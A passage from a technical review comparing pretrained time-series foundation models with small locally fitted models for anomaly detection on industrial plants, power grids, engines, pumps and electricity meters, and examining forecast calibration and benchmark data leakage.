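This remedy also stops the monitor from learning from legitimate changes. If the operators permanently change the tank's working level to 60 cm, the alarm will continue until somebody resets the window. The model is also forecasting from its own forecasts, so small errors can build up over a long fault, as they did for DeepAR in the aircraft tests. Finally, the filter has to catch the fault at its start. A slow drift that never looks suspicious would still enter the window reading by reading.

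Anand, Nguyen and Pappas (2026), in *Attack Detection using Time Series Foundation Models*, built a similar safeguard into a monitor for a power grid. The simulated grid is a standard test network with 14 nodes that supplies 34 measurements 50 times a second. It already had a conventional detector based on a mathematical model of the grid. They added TimesFM, which does not use the grid's equations, as a second detector, so that either one might catch data tampering that the other missed.

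The monitor starts by storing 110 readings to give TimesFM something to read. Over the next 200, it compares each one-step forecast with what happens and estimates Σ, the covariance of the errors. This matrix records how large the error on each measurement usually is and how the errors move together. After that, the score for a vector of errors r is

g = rᵀ Σ⁻¹ r

An error counts for more on a measurement that TimesFM usually forecasts well. The operator chooses a false-alarm rate, which determines the threshold, assuming the errors are normally distributed. The monitor adds nothing to the context window while an alarm is sounding.

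Anand and colleagues tested two kinds of tampering, with ten trials of each. For one kind, the TimesFM detector sounded throughout, while the conventional detector sounded only at the beginning. For the other, TimesFM detected the tampering in every trial and the conventional detector never sounded. This result is much better than the water plant's, and the frozen window is a plausible reason for part of the difference.

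It is not good evidence about lasting faults, though. The second kind of tampering lasted about 50 steps and the context window held 100, so the fault could not have filled the window even without the safeguard. Anand and colleagues also did not run the detector without the frozen window, which would have shown how much the freezing contributed. A frozen window may also suit a grid in steady operation better than a plant whose tanks fill and drain. In the plant, the forecast would stay fixed while the water levels changed, and the alarm might continue after the fault had ended.

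The detector still depends on a little local data. It needs 310 readings before it can start, which takes about six seconds. Someone has to know that the 200 used for calibration are clean, because a fault already present would be counted as normal error. In this case, even 200 clean readings were too few. With 34 measurements, Σ has 595 separate entries to estimate, and the false-alarm rate in normal operation was slightly higher than intended. Anand and colleagues expect a longer clean window to lower it. They had set the conventional detector to a rate of 0.1%, which at fifty readings a second already means a false alarm every 20 seconds on average.

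### Models pretrained to find anomalies

All these methods use a model trained to forecast and rely on its errors to reveal faults. Lan and colleagues instead trained their model, TimeRCD, to label anomalies directly. A part of the network trained for this purpose scores each stretch of a series by comparing it with the rest of the context window.

Real recordings contain too few labelled faults for such training, so Lan and colleagues generated 2.5 billion artificial data points. Their program creates a series with its own trend, cycle and noise, links several series so that a change in one affects others after a delay, and then breaks the pattern in one of more than twenty ways. The same shape can be normal in one series and a fault in another. For example, a spike is normal in a series of spikes but an anomaly among square waves. The model therefore has to work out from the window what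 is normal there, because memorising what faults look like is not enough.

Training on labels made a large difference. On UCR, a public collection of single-channel time series, the network scored 0.336 on VUS-PR, a variant of AUPRC that tolerates small errors in where an anomaly starts and ends. The same network scored only 0.041 when Lan and colleagues used its reconstruction error instead of the trained score. Across 16 datasets and four metrics, TimeRCD came first among the zero-shot models in 38 of 64 comparisons.

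On SWaT, TimeRCD scored well below the best models trained on the plant's own data. With a window of 5,000 readings, it reached an F1 of 0.344, compared with 0.628 for USAD, the best of those models, and 0.228 for TimesFM. Its VUS-PR was 0.185, compared with 0.474 for the best local model and 0.194 for TimesFM. If the data kept their original rate of one reading a second, 5,000 readings span 83 minutes, longer than any attack Goh and colleagues describe. A window long enough to include some normal operation was evidently not enough for TimeRCD to match the best local models.

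TimeRCD still infers what is normal from the data it is checking, and Lan and colleagues acknowledge that it can partly treat anomalies as normal when they make up much of the window. The clearest case is the Stock dataset, which is full of outliers. TimeRCD's F1 there was 0.196, while TimesFM scored 0.891 using ordinary forecast errors. Training directly on anomalies therefore improves the score in many settings but does not remove the weakness that Uray and colleagues found.

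*Anlu* (Lan, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by part of the same group, gives a frozen foundation model for anomaly detection a separate record of normal operation, which is read by a small trained component added to the model. The record serves the same purpose as the fixed normal level in the tank example, except that an operator can replace it without retraining anything.

If a fault is recognisable from the data alone, the model can learn to find it and ignore the reference. To prevent this, the training examples show the same stretch of data with two different references, and label some moments as faulty under one and normal under the other. For example, a missing pulse is a fault if the reference has a pulse in every cycle, but not if the reference also skips some. A model that ignores the reference must give such a moment the same fault probability p both times. Its average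 training loss there is −½ log p − ½ log(1 − p), which is at least log 2, the value at p = ½, so the model can get a lower loss only by using the reference.

Lan, Gao and colleagues used up to 10,000 readings from the start of each of 350 single-channel series as the reference. This raised the average VUS-PR from 0.542 to 0.607. Replacing the reference values with zeros lowered the average to 0.499, so the gain came from the content of the reference. In 35 of the 350 series, the reference itself contained anomalies.

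They have not reported a result for SWaT, whose 51 channels and long faults would make it a harder test. The plant's seven days of normal operation would provide ample reference data. A new plant would have to record reference data for each operating regime, and someone would have to make sure the monitor was using the right set.

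## Pretrained models against small local models on engines, pumps and meters

An operator with recordings of normal running can use them as a reference for a pretrained model or fit a small model to the recordings instead. Wen and Chen compared the two options on jet engines, pumps and electricity meters, leaving the pretrained models' parameters unchanged. The small models were clearly better on the engines and pumps, and about as good on the meters.

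### Engines close to failure

The engine data come from C-MAPSS, a NASA program that simulates turbofan engines as they wear out. Wen and Chen used one of its four datasets, which covers 100 engines. *Grounding Time-Series Foundation Models in Digital Twin Topology for Predictive Maintenance* (Ma, Flanigan and Bergés, 2026) describes this set as one of the two simpler ones, because every engine runs at sea level under the same conditions. It also has only one kind of fault. After each operating cycle, roughly one flight, 21 sensors report temperatures, pressures, speeds and flows. Every engine runs until it fails, after 128 to 362 cycles.

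The data contain no labelled anomalies, so Wen and Chen based their labels on when each engine failed. They slid a 30-cycle window along each engine's life and labelled a window dangerous if it ended within 30 cycles of the failure. That gives 31 dangerous windows per engine, or 3,100 out of 17,731 (about 17%). The cut-off is arbitrary. An engine 31 cycles from failure counts as safe although it is already badly worn, so some of the alarms counted as false are only early.

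They tested the engines in five groups of 20. For each group, they fitted the small models to 512 safe windows from the other 80 engines. One small model was an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it. It learns to rebuild safe windows, so a large rebuilding error suggests something has changed. The other was an isolation forest, the method that Uray and colleagues applied to TimesFM's embeddings on the water plant.

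The pretrained model was MOMENT-small, which was trained to fill in hidden stretches of many different time series. Wen and Chen used its reconstruction error as one anomaly score and got another by fitting an isolation forest to its embeddings.

| Monitor | AUROC | AUPRC | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 0.957 | 0.896 | 0.824 | 0.775 |
| Isolation forest on sensor readings | 0.952 | 0.887 | 0.813 | 0.766 |
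| MOMENT, rebuilding error | 0.731 | 0.308 | 0.079 | 0.259 |
| MOMENT embeddings and isolation forest | 0.637 | 0.239 | not reported | not reported |

Random guessing would give an AUPRC of about 0.17, so MOMENT's 0.308 is weak. The ranking was the same at cut-offs of 15, 20, 30 and 40 cycles, with the autoencoder's AUROC always above 0.93 and MOMENT's always below 0.77.

The comparison between the two isolation forests is the most informative because only their input differs. The detector scored 0.952 on the plain sensor readings and 0.637 on MOMENT's embeddings. The embeddings had evidently lost most of what distinguishes a worn engine from a healthy one, or at least made it harder to detect. The water plant showed a similar but smaller drop, though those two figures came from different studies.

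A possible explanation from Kim and colleagues, which may also apply to the water plant, is that many pretrained models remove each window's mean and variance before processing it. Engine wear shows up largely as a slow change in level, such as a gradual rise in temperature, and this rescaling leaves only the slope within the 30 cycles. Kim and colleagues put the mean and variance back into the score without retraining the model, and report large gains on 40 benchmark datasets. Wen and Chen did not try this, so nobody knows how much of the gap on the engines it would close.

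### An alarm that caught 8% of the danger

The model has a recall of only 0.079 despite an AUROC of 0.731 because Wen and Chen set the alarm threshold at the 95th percentile of each monitor's scores on the training windows. This rule needs no examples of failure and should trigger an alarm on about 5% of normal windows.

The reported precision and recall give a rough false-alarm rate for each model. MOMENT caught 7.9% of the 3,100 dangerous windows, or about 245. Since 25.9% of its alarms were correct, it raised about 945 alarms, of which 700 were false. That is 4.8% of the 14,631 safe windows, almost exactly the rate the threshold was meant to allow. The same calculation for the autoencoder gives 5.1%. At nearly equal false-alarm rates, the autoencoder caught 82% of the dangerous windows and MOMENT caught 8%, compared with the 5% expected from an alarm that sounded at random one time in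 twenty.

AUROC obscures this because it averages over every possible threshold, so the low AUPRC was the better indicator. MOMENT tended to score dangerous windows higher than safe ones, but its very highest scores went almost equally to safe and dangerous windows.

### The sound of a failing pump

The pump data come from MIMII, a collection of factory machine sounds recorded with realistic background noise. Each file is a recording of a normal or a faulty machine, so the labels are real, unlike the engine labels. Wen and Chen turned the recordings into spectrograms, grids that show how loud each band of frequencies is at each moment. In each of five rounds, they used recordings from four pumps, with 160 normal recordings for fitting and 320 recordings, half of them faulty, for testing.

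The best small model was a one-class support vector machine (SVM), which draws a boundary around the normal examples and scores new ones by how far outside it they fall. Its AUROC was 0.694, compared with 0.550 for MOMENT's reconstruction error, which is close to chance. MOMENT was pretrained on time series rather than sound. Wen and Chen did not include a model pretrained on audio, which would have been a more natural candidate.

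The SVM would not make a good alarm either. It caught 59% of the faulty recordings with a precision of 0.633, which implies false alarms on about 34% of the normal ones, although its threshold was meant to allow 5%. MOMENT's false-alarm rate works out at about 4%. A likely cause is that Wen and Chen set the SVM's threshold on the same 160 recordings they had fitted it to. A model usually gives lower scores to the data it was fitted to than to similar new data, and 160 examples are few for a grid of 4,096 numbers. A frozen model avoids this bias because it isn't fitted to any data from the site. An operator who fits a small model should set its threshold on normal recordings that were not used to fit it.

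### Better forecasts of electricity use, similar alarms

For the third setting, Wen and Chen took hourly readings from 12 electricity meters at nine sites in BDG2, a public collection of building data. Each meter had at least 12,000 readings. The pretrained models were TimesFM 2.5 and Chronos-T5 tiny, which read the previous 48 hours and forecast the next. The local models were ridge regression, a simple linear method, and LightGBM, which combines many small decision trees. They forecast from the calendar and the readings one hour and 24 hours earlier. The anomaly score was the forecast error.

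BDG2 has no record of equipment faults, so Wen and Chen inserted six-hour disturbances into the test readings, aiming to affect about 1% of them. The disturbances were of ten types, including spikes, slow drifts and meters stuck at one value. The overall scores exclude one type, missing readings, which can be detected without a model.

TimesFM made the best forecasts, with a mean absolute error of 9.31, against 10.32 for Chronos. Relative to the size of the readings, its error was less than half that of Chronos, 10% against 22%. But it was hardly any better at finding the disturbances:

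| Forecaster | AUROC | AUPRC | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM 2.5 | 0.724 | 0.158 | 0.629 | 0.041 |
| Chronos-T5 tiny | 0.722 | 0.146 | 0.636 | 0.039 |
| LightGBM | 0.704 | 0.164 | 0.356 | 0.065 |
| Ridge regression | 0.685 | 0.155 | 0.301 | 0.074 |

Much of the pretrained models' higher recall probably came from raising alarms more often. If 1% of the readings were altered, the figures work out to false alarms in roughly 15% of normal hours for TimesFM, or three to four a day on each meter, compared with about 5% for LightGBM.

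Average error is a poor guide to how well a forecaster will work as an alarm, because the threshold depends on the largest errors on a normal day, and the average doesn't show how large those are. Suppose forecaster A is always wrong by 5 units, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. Forecaster B is wrong by 2 units in nine hours out of ten, and by 20 in the remaining hour, when the building opens. B is better on average, with an error of 3.8. Now a fault adds 12 units to the reading. A's threshold can be set just above 5 without causing false alarms, and the fault produces errors of 7 or 17, so A catches it every time. B's threshold has to be above 20, but outside the opening hour the fault produces errors of only 10 or 14. B misses the fault in all of those hours and in half of the opening hours.

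Every model detected spikes and sudden drops fairly easily, but none did well on a meter stuck at a plausible value or on a delayed response. In those cases the reading can stay close to what a good forecast predicts.

The test was also easier for forecasters than a real meter would be. Wen and Chen altered the readings but not the forecasts or the context windows, so a disturbance could never enter the window and become part of what the model treated as normal, as the lasting faults did in the water plant.

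### What it costs to run the monitor

Wen and Chen timed the autoencoder and MOMENT on the same RTX 4090 graphics card, excluding the time to load the models and prepare the data. For one engine window, the autoencoder typically took 0.29 milliseconds and MOMENT took 13.4. For 16 windows at once, the autoencoder still took about 0.27 milliseconds, while MOMENT took 50. The saved autoencoder occupies 13.8 kilobytes and MOMENT about 138 megabytes, ten thousand times as much.

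A 13-millisecond delay is no problem for an engine that produces one row of data per flight or for an hourly meter, but it is too long for the driverless racing cars, which had a 10-millisecond control cycle. For a pump with a cheap chip, model size may be a tighter limit than speed, because the chip might hold the autoencoder but not MOMENT.

The timings don't include engineers' time, which foundation models are supposed to save. According to Ma and colleagues, a factory that relies on dedicated models ends up with a library of them, sometimes several for one task under different operating conditions, and engineers have to design, train and update each one. A frozen model shared by a thousand machines could be cheaper overall even if every call costs fifty times as much, but only if it works, and it did not work on the engines.

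### How far the comparison reaches

MOMENT-small and Chronos-T5 tiny are small models from 2024, and TimesFM 2.5 is one version behind the latest. Wen and Chen did not fine-tune any of them. They ran MOMENT only on the engines and pumps, and the two forecasters, Chronos and TimesFM, only on the meters, so their results do not show how a forecaster would have done on an engine. Their suitably narrow conclusion is that, under these conditions, a pretrained model is an option to test rather than a default replacement for a fitted one.

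The engines all ran under a single operating condition, which made the job easy for the small models. Ma and colleagues trained a small output layer on the frozen embeddings of five pretrained models to predict how many cycles an engine had left, capped at 125. The pretrained models fell further behind dedicated models when the engines ran under six conditions instead of one. With one condition, TimesFM 2.5 had a typical error of 17.9 cycles, compared with 16.1 for an older dedicated network and 12.2 for the best dedicated model. With six conditions, the best of the five pretrained models had an error of 37.4 and TimesFM had one of 52.0, compared with 16.3 for the best dedicated model.

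Part of that gap may come from how the data was prepared. The best dedicated model scaled the readings separately for each operating condition, whereas the pretrained models received readings scaled the same way across all conditions, so a change of altitude could look like wear. Scaling by condition still requires local knowledge from someone at the site.

Park and Yoon (2026) got a similar result for untuned models in a broader comparison, *A Comparative Study of Adaptation Strategies for Time Series Foundation Models*. They tested twelve versions of Moirai, Chronos and Time-MoE on 23 collections of single-channel series. The best untuned model had an AUPRC of 0.346, slightly above the 0.332 of LSTMAD, a locally trained network with about 10,000 parameters. On VUS-PR, a variant that tolerates small timing errors, the best untuned model scored 0.319 and SAND, a local method, scored 0.353.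 LSTMAD also had the higher AUROC. Park and Yoon conclude that untuned foundation models consistently beat traditional methods, but their tables show a tie at best, as they largely acknowledge when discussing them. The results in the tables also fit Zhu and colleagues' finding that one-line scores do about as well as pretrained models.

### Pretrained models with some local training

In Park and Yoon's experiments, fine-tuning on local data raised Time-MoE's VUS-PR from 0.318 to 0.392, enough to beat every local method. For the other two models, methods that train at most about 2% as many parameters as the model contains often did as well as full fine-tuning. The gains may be somewhat overstated, because Park and Yoon reported the learning rate that gave the best average results. Still, all three models improved, and the training needed no labelled faults because each model kept learning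 its original forecasting task.

The drilling study, *Are Time Series Foundation Models Ready for Oil and Gas Drilling*, used the same kind of tuning. It tested how well models detect abnormal torque and abnormal hookload (the weight hanging from the rig's hook), which can be early signs that the drill pipe is getting stuck. Chronos-2 had the highest F1 on both. Tuning it on drilling data improved the torque results substantially but the hookload results only a little, which suggests that most of its hookload performance came from pretraining. The hookload result is the most encouraging one for a pretrained model with little local training. On torque, however, a small network with 5 million parameters came close to Chronos-2, which has 120 million, and ran much faster.

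Other favourable results depended on records of actual failures. El-Ghoussani, De Vita and colleagues (2026), in *Time-Series Foundation Model Embeddings for Remaining Useful Life Estimation*, predicted how many days two types of Nokia device had left before their next repair. They froze Chronos-2 and trained a small network on its embeddings, using labels from repair logs. The average error for one device type was 44 days, against 88 for the best network trained from scratch. For the other it was 64 days against 95. The competing networks had the same labels, so the improvement came from pretraining. But the first device type alone had about 297,000 labelled samples, and a new site would have few.

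*ChronosAD* (Khan, Capogrosso and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest scores of all, but they are also the easiest to misread because part of the system is trained on labelled data. Each channel passes through a frozen Chronos model, then through a detector that learns from examples labelled normal or abnormal. Across 11 benchmarks, including heart recordings, machine bearings and the SWaT water plant, the system's average AUROC was 0.972, compared with 0.924 for the best competitor.

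Most of the competitors, however, had no labelled anomalies to learn from. A detector that has seen examples of the faults should beat one that has not, whether or not it uses a foundation model. SWaT's week of normal operation contains no attacks, so the labelled attacks must have come from the same four days as the test. Khan and colleagues acknowledge this difference in access to labels, and present their system as a complement for cases where labels exist.

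They also removed Chronos and kept the trained detector, which comes closer to measuring the value of pretraining. The average AUROC fell from 0.972 to 0.788, but the drop was very uneven across datasets. On two sets of heart recordings, the detector did almost as well without Chronos as with it (0.972 against 0.976, and 0.995 against 1). On a set of gestures, which accounts for nearly half of the total drop, its AUROC fell to 0.083. A score so far below 0.5 means that the detector ranked normal and abnormal cases almost entirely in reverse, which looks more like a failure in training than a lack of information.

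### How long a site goes without normal data

The choice therefore depends mainly on whether the site has recordings of its own normal running. If it does, a pretrained model is worth using only if it outperforms a small model fitted to those recordings, which will probably require some tuning on the same data. Without recordings, nobody can fit the small model, and a frozen pretrained model with a weak score may be better than no monitor.

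Wen and Chen did not test a site with no data. Even MOMENT used the 512 normal windows to scale the sensor readings and set the threshold. They also kept the number of windows at 512, so their results do not show how few a small model needs. If 50 were enough, a frozen model would be the only choice for just a short period.

The time needed to record enough data for a small model depends on how fast the system produces readings. Because windows can overlap, 512 windows of 30 steps need only 541 consecutive readings. An hourly meter supplies those in just over three weeks. An engine that flies twice a day would need nine months at one reading per flight, and every engine in the set that Wen and Chen used fails within 362 cycles, so the operator would have to pool recordings from several engines. The readings must also cover the conditions in which the monitor will work. Three weeks of electricity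 use in May don't show how much heating will add in January, and a small model fitted to them might raise a false alarm on the first cold morning.

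## Whether forecast probabilities hold on new data

At a site with no recordings of normal operation, the pretrained model's own probabilities are the only guide to how unusual a reading is. Two studies of such probabilities reached different conclusions. *Beyond Accuracy* (Adler, Chang and colleagues, 2025) concludes that five time-series foundation models are well calibrated. *Evaluating Accuracy and Probabilistic Reliability of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models* (Michael, Symeonides and Trihinas, 2026) found models whose prediction intervals missed most of the values they should have contained. Much of the difference comes from how far ahead the models had to forecast.

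### Small errors at 64 steps

Adler and colleagues ran Chronos-Bolt, TimesFM 2.0, Moirai 2.0, TiRex and YingLong zero-shot on six kinds of data. The models read up to 512 past values and forecast the next 64. The main measure was the probabilistic calibration error (PCE):

PCE = average over q of | q − share of values at or below the predicted q-quantile |

Here q takes the nine values 0.1, 0.2, ..., 0.9. A PCE of 0 is perfect, and 0.5 is the worst possible.

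As a toy example, suppose a model forecasts three quantiles of a pump's pressure for each of 20 readings. Four readings fall at or below the predicted 10th percentile, ten at or below the predicted median, and 16 at or below the predicted 90th percentile. The shares are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, so the errors are 0.1, 0 and 0.1, and their average, the PCE, is 0.067. That is only slightly above 0.05, the level below which Adler and colleagues loosely count a forecast as well calibrated. Yet eight of the 20 readings lie outside the interval between the 10th and 90th percentiles, which should miss only four. A monitor that raised an alarm whenever a reading left this interval would raise twice as many false alarms as planned.

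The study compared the pretrained models with N-BEATS, a neural network trained on each dataset, and ARIMA, a classical statistical method fitted to each series:

| Data | One step | PCE, five pretrained models | PCE, N-BEATS | PCE, ARIMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online reviews | 1 hour | 0.012–0.015 | 0.061 | 0.176 |
| Shop sales | 1 day | 0.031–0.052 | 0.108 | 0.131 |
| Blood glucose | 5 minutes | 0.031–0.050 | 0.092 | 0.141 |
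| Heart rate | 1 second | 0.048–0.077 | 0.121 | 0.204 |
| Crime reports | 1 day | 0.014–0.035 | 0.103 | 0.168 |
| US patents | 1 month | 0.154–0.259 | 0.242 | 0.247 |

Excluding patents, 20 of the pretrained models' 25 scores are 0.05 or lower. The models also showed no general tendency to make intervals too narrow or too wide. Adler and colleagues suggest this is because the models were trained on the pinball loss, which rewards accurate quantiles.

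The absolute errors are better evidence than the lead over ARIMA. ARIMA's intervals were about twice as wide as they should have been on a test series of pure random noise, where ARIMA can in principle be perfect. This suggests a problem in how the study set up ARIMA or computed its intervals, and the same problem may have inflated ARIMA's errors on the real data.

Every method did badly on patents, and YingLong did worse than both baselines. The likely cause is that 64 months is long enough for a trend to change. Adler and colleagues describe this dataset as difficult and note that each month's count depends on little beyond the previous month or two, but that is a less likely cause because blood glucose also depends mainly on recent values, and the models were well calibrated there. For four of the five models, the intervals covered only 3 to 9 percentage points less than they should have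 on average. That shortfall is too small to explain such a high PCE, so the whole predicted range was probably too high or too low. On a slowly changing machine, the same error would produce a long run of false alarms on one side of the range.

A monitor that should rarely raise an alarm depends on quantiles much further out than the 10th and 90th percentiles, the only ones used in the tail test in the appendix to *Beyond Accuracy*. Errors at those two levels were mostly smaller than the average across all nine levels, except for overconfident models such as YingLong. *Beyond Accuracy* recommends that later work test levels such as 0.1% and 99.9%.

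*Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) tested four models at the 1st and 99th percentiles on 42 datasets. Chronos-2's average error fell from 0.058 at the 10th percentile to 0.010 at the 1st. An error of 0.010 is still as large as the 1% probability being forecast. It could mean that 2% of readings fall below a limit meant for 1%, which would double the false alarms. For Sundial, a model that generates random samples of the future, the average error at the 1st percentile was 0.154, so roughly 16% of values fell below that limit.

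### A collapse at 1,800 steps

Michael and colleagues tested six models: Chronos-2, TiRex, Moirai 2.0, Sundial, Toto and a newer TimesFM. They chose two recent datasets to avoid data the models had trained on. One contains second-by-second vehicle counts from a junction in Iași, Romania, and the other contains hourly electricity use on Poland's national grid in 2024 and 2025. A third dataset, daily prices of a fund that tracks the S&P 500 share index, goes back to 1993.

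Their measure looks at a single interval, from the 10th to the 90th percentile:

coverage error = | share of values outside the interval − 0.20 |

At ten steps ahead on the traffic count, TimesFM and Moirai were almost perfectly calibrated. At 1,800 steps, or half an hour, TimesFM's coverage error was 0.73, meaning that 93% of values fell outside an interval that should have missed 20%. For Moirai, 76% fell outside. The coverage errors of Chronos-2 and TiRex stayed below 0.06 at every distance. PatchTST, a small network trained on the preceding stretch of the same traffic data, did about as badly as TimesFM, with an error of 0.70.

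The recording lasted about two hours and contains 7,478 readings. Each test at this distance needs 4,500 consecutive readings, and each new test starts 1,800 readings after the last, so only two fit. At ten steps ahead, 656 fit. The 93% therefore comes from one hour of traffic at one junction, and another hour might give a quite different figure. An unusual hour cannot fully explain the result, though, because Chronos-2 and TiRex forecast the same values with nearly the right coverage. Michael and colleagues also report that TimesFM's and Moirai's calibration worsened on the share prices as they forecast further ahead, and that data allowed 31 tests even at the longest distance.

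### How a forecast loses its uncertainty

Many forecasting models can predict only a limited number of steps in one pass. The TimesFM version that Adler and colleagues tested predicts up to 128. To forecast further, it adds its own mean or median forecast to the context window as if it were observed data, then forecasts the next stretch. Even if the first pass produces a wide range of possible values, only one value per step enters the window, and the second pass treats that value as known.

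The effect is easy to calculate for a tank whose level drifts at random, with a typical change (standard deviation) of 1 cm per step. After h steps the typical error of the best forecast is √h cm. Suppose a model knows this rule perfectly but forecasts 100 steps per pass:

| Steps ahead | Typical error the model assumes (cm) | True typical error (cm) | Actual coverage of its 80% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
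| 100 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 80% |
| 101 | 1.0 | 10.0 | 10% |
| 200 | 10.0 | 14.1 | 64% |
| 1,701 | 1.0 | 41.2 | 2% |
| 1,800 | 10.0 | 42.4 | 24% |

At step 101 the model computes its interval as if the gauge had just been read, so the interval shrinks to a tenth of the correct width. It widens again during each pass, but the true uncertainty keeps growing, and the interval falls further short of it.

Vehicle counts keep returning to a typical level, so these restarts should harm traffic forecasts less than tank forecasts. For traffic, the smoothness of median forecasts probably matters more. After several passes, the latest part of the context window consists of median forecasts, which vary much less than real counts, so a model that estimates future variation from recent variation will predict too narrow a range.

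Models can preserve the uncertainty in several ways. Moirai 2.0 makes nine copies of the context window and extends each with a different predicted quantile. It then predicts nine quantiles for each copy and reduces these 81 values to nine again. Toto instead draws random values from its forecast and feeds them back in. It repeats this many times, and each run gives one possible future. Adler and colleagues used 100 runs, which gave better calibration than the copying method but took far more computation.

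TiRex treats the future as a run of missing values instead of feeding its own forecasts back in as input, according to *Foundation Models and Fine-Tuning* (2026). It can do this because its training hides several consecutive patches of a series at a time, a technique that *Timestral* traces to TiRex. The model learns to forecast each hidden patch from the real data before the gap, without using its own forecasts for the patches in between.

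The results on the traffic count follow the order this explanation would predict:

| Model | What it feeds back | Coverage error at 1,800 steps | Values outside the 80% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM | One forecast path | 0.73 | 93% |
| Moirai 2.0 | One path per quantile | 0.56 | 76% |
| Toto | Many random paths | 0.07 | 13% or 27% |
| TiRex | Nothing | Below 0.06 | Between 14% and 26% |

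Michael and colleagues attribute Toto's result to the shape of its predicted distribution, a mixture that allows for extreme values. But when Adler and colleagues fitted different kinds of output to the same models, a similar mixture was no better calibrated than plain quantiles, so the random paths are a more likely reason. Chronos-2's success is harder to explain. Michael and colleagues attribute it partly to turning numbers into a fixed vocabulary of tokens, but that is how the original Chronos works. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration* classes Chronos-2 among the models that predict quantiles directly, like TimesFM and Moirai 2.0.

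Newer models are also designed to avoid feeding forecasts back in as input. *t0* describes a model that forecasts up to 1,024 steps in one pass. It uses copies, one for each of its five quantiles, only for longer forecasts.

### How far the two studies disagree

The two studies largely agree on forecasts of similar length. Michael and colleagues found that TimesFM and Moirai were well calibrated at ten steps. Adler and colleagues extended some forecasts to 256 steps, and every model that used its own forecasts as input became overconfident, while TiRex and YingLong did not. Forecast length therefore explains most of the difference between the studies for TimesFM and Moirai, the two models with the most striking results.

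The gap also looks larger than it is because the two measures have different scales. Suppose a forecast is so overconfident that all nine quantiles equal a correct median. Its interval has no width and contains no values, so the coverage error is 0.80. Half of the values fall below each quantile, so the nine PCE errors are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and the PCE is only 0.22. A coverage error of 0.73 and a PCE of 0.05 are still very different results, but the difference is smaller than the fifteenfold ratio suggests.

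Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of models. Sundial, which was only in the later study, was overconfident on electricity use and share prices. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models*, a much larger study of 14 models and 55 datasets, confirms this overconfidence. Sundial's 80% interval contained only 40% of the values, even on short forecasts. Eleven of the other models had a PCE between 0.048 and 0.075, slightly worse than in most of Adler and colleagues' tests. The data also matter, because at 64 steps the patents forecasts failed while the others succeeded.

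Many monitors look only a few steps ahead (the trained aircraft monitor looked three seconds ahead), so the collapse at long distances may not affect them. It is more likely to affect a monitor that must warn an operator half an hour before a failure. Forecast Fallback, which keeps faults out of the context window by replacing suspicious readings with the model's own forecasts, is also more vulnerable. During a long fault, the window would fill with the same smooth values that seem to have caused TimesFM's errors. If the anomaly score depended on the width of the predicted range, the monitor might then keep sounding the alarm after the fault had ended.

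### Whether the data were really new

Calibration on a benchmark is weak evidence of calibration at a new site if the benchmark was part of the model's training data. In *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025) checked papers, appendices and sometimes source code to see how the developers of 22 published models had used each dataset: for pretraining, for fine-tuning and testing, or only for zero-shot tests. Of the 401 datasets they identified, only 6% had never been in any model's training data.

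Such overlaps are hard to find because datasets circulate under several names and in altered forms. Elecdemand, a set of electricity readings, is part of a larger Australian set, but with every value divided by 1,000. A developer who compared names or values would not notice the match.

Exposure to test data can greatly improve a model's measured accuracy. Meyer and colleagues summarise an experiment with two versions of Moirai, one of which had seen some of the test data. That version's percentage error was 8 points lower on short forecasts and 29 points lower on long ones, and the largest model benefited most. The exact averages are doubtful because twelve of the figures listed for one dataset are identical to figures for another.

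A model can also gain an unfair advantage without seeing the test series. In an experiment on public transport in Madrid, a model trained on other kinds of transport forecast metro ridership. Its average error was 248 when the training data covered the test period, compared with 439 when the data ended before it. The error was lower because the model had learned from bus and train ridership what happened in the city during those weeks.

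Meyer and colleagues repeated the idea with the stock market crash of early 2020. They trained two small models on 484 series, including seven share indices, and had them forecast the S&P 500, which neither had seen. The first model's index data stopped before the pandemic, while the second's ran to the end of 2020. The second model's error during the crash was about 12% lower on average, and it did better in eight of ten runs, even though the extra data made up less than 1% of the training set. One of the seven indices was the Dow Jones, which contains many of the same companies as the S&P 500, so the second model had trained on data very similar to what it was asked to forecast.

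They therefore propose that test data be both new and later than any tested model's training data. The Polish electricity data may fail the second condition, because they begin in 2024, before the models came out. A model might then have trained on demand from the same period in neighbouring countries, which responds to much of the same weather and many of the same holidays.

In *TSFMAudit*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2026) try to detect leaked data from a model's behaviour. They briefly fine-tune the model on the suspect dataset and record how fast the model's error falls and how far its parameters move. If the error falls quickly while the parameters barely move, the model may have seen the data before. An easy dataset can produce the same pattern, so they repeat the test with four reference models that were never trained on time series. A simple classifier compares the results, using a threshold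 strict enough that it flags no dataset in a group believed to be clean.

The detector performed weakly in its main test, which covered six models and 187 datasets. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on leaked and clean data, was 0.60, where guessing gives 0.50. It classified 97% of cases as clean on TIME, a benchmark assembled after the models' release, but this is limited evidence that TIME had not leaked. If the detector also classified 97% of clean datasets correctly in the main test, it caught only about a quarter of the leaked ones, so it would probably classify most benchmarks as clean, whether or not they had leaked.

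The labels in the main test come from the models' documentation, and they conflict with Adler and colleagues' assumption that only Moirai 2.0 and YingLong, among their models, had trained on the M5 shop sales data. Li, Xie and colleagues also list M5 as a documented source for TiRex and the original Chronos, though not for TimesFM. This additional exposure had no apparent effect on the scores. TimesFM's PCE on M5 was 0.036, close to the 0.031 for TiRex and 0.033 for Chronos-Bolt, while Moirai 2.0 and YingLong had the highest errors. None of these studies directly measured the effect of leakage on calibration.

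### Satellites

*Beyond Earthbound Benchmarks*, a paper from a workshop at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICLR, tests such models zero-shot on satellite telemetry, which is further from the usual training data. According to its summary, this is the first systematic test of its kind.

The data come from the European Space Agency's benchmark for anomaly detection, and the models were TimesFM 2.5, Chronos-2, TiRex and Credence. Most models beat a simple forecast that repeats the previous cycle. Chronos-2 had the best single-value forecasts, and Credence had the best score for full predicted distributions.

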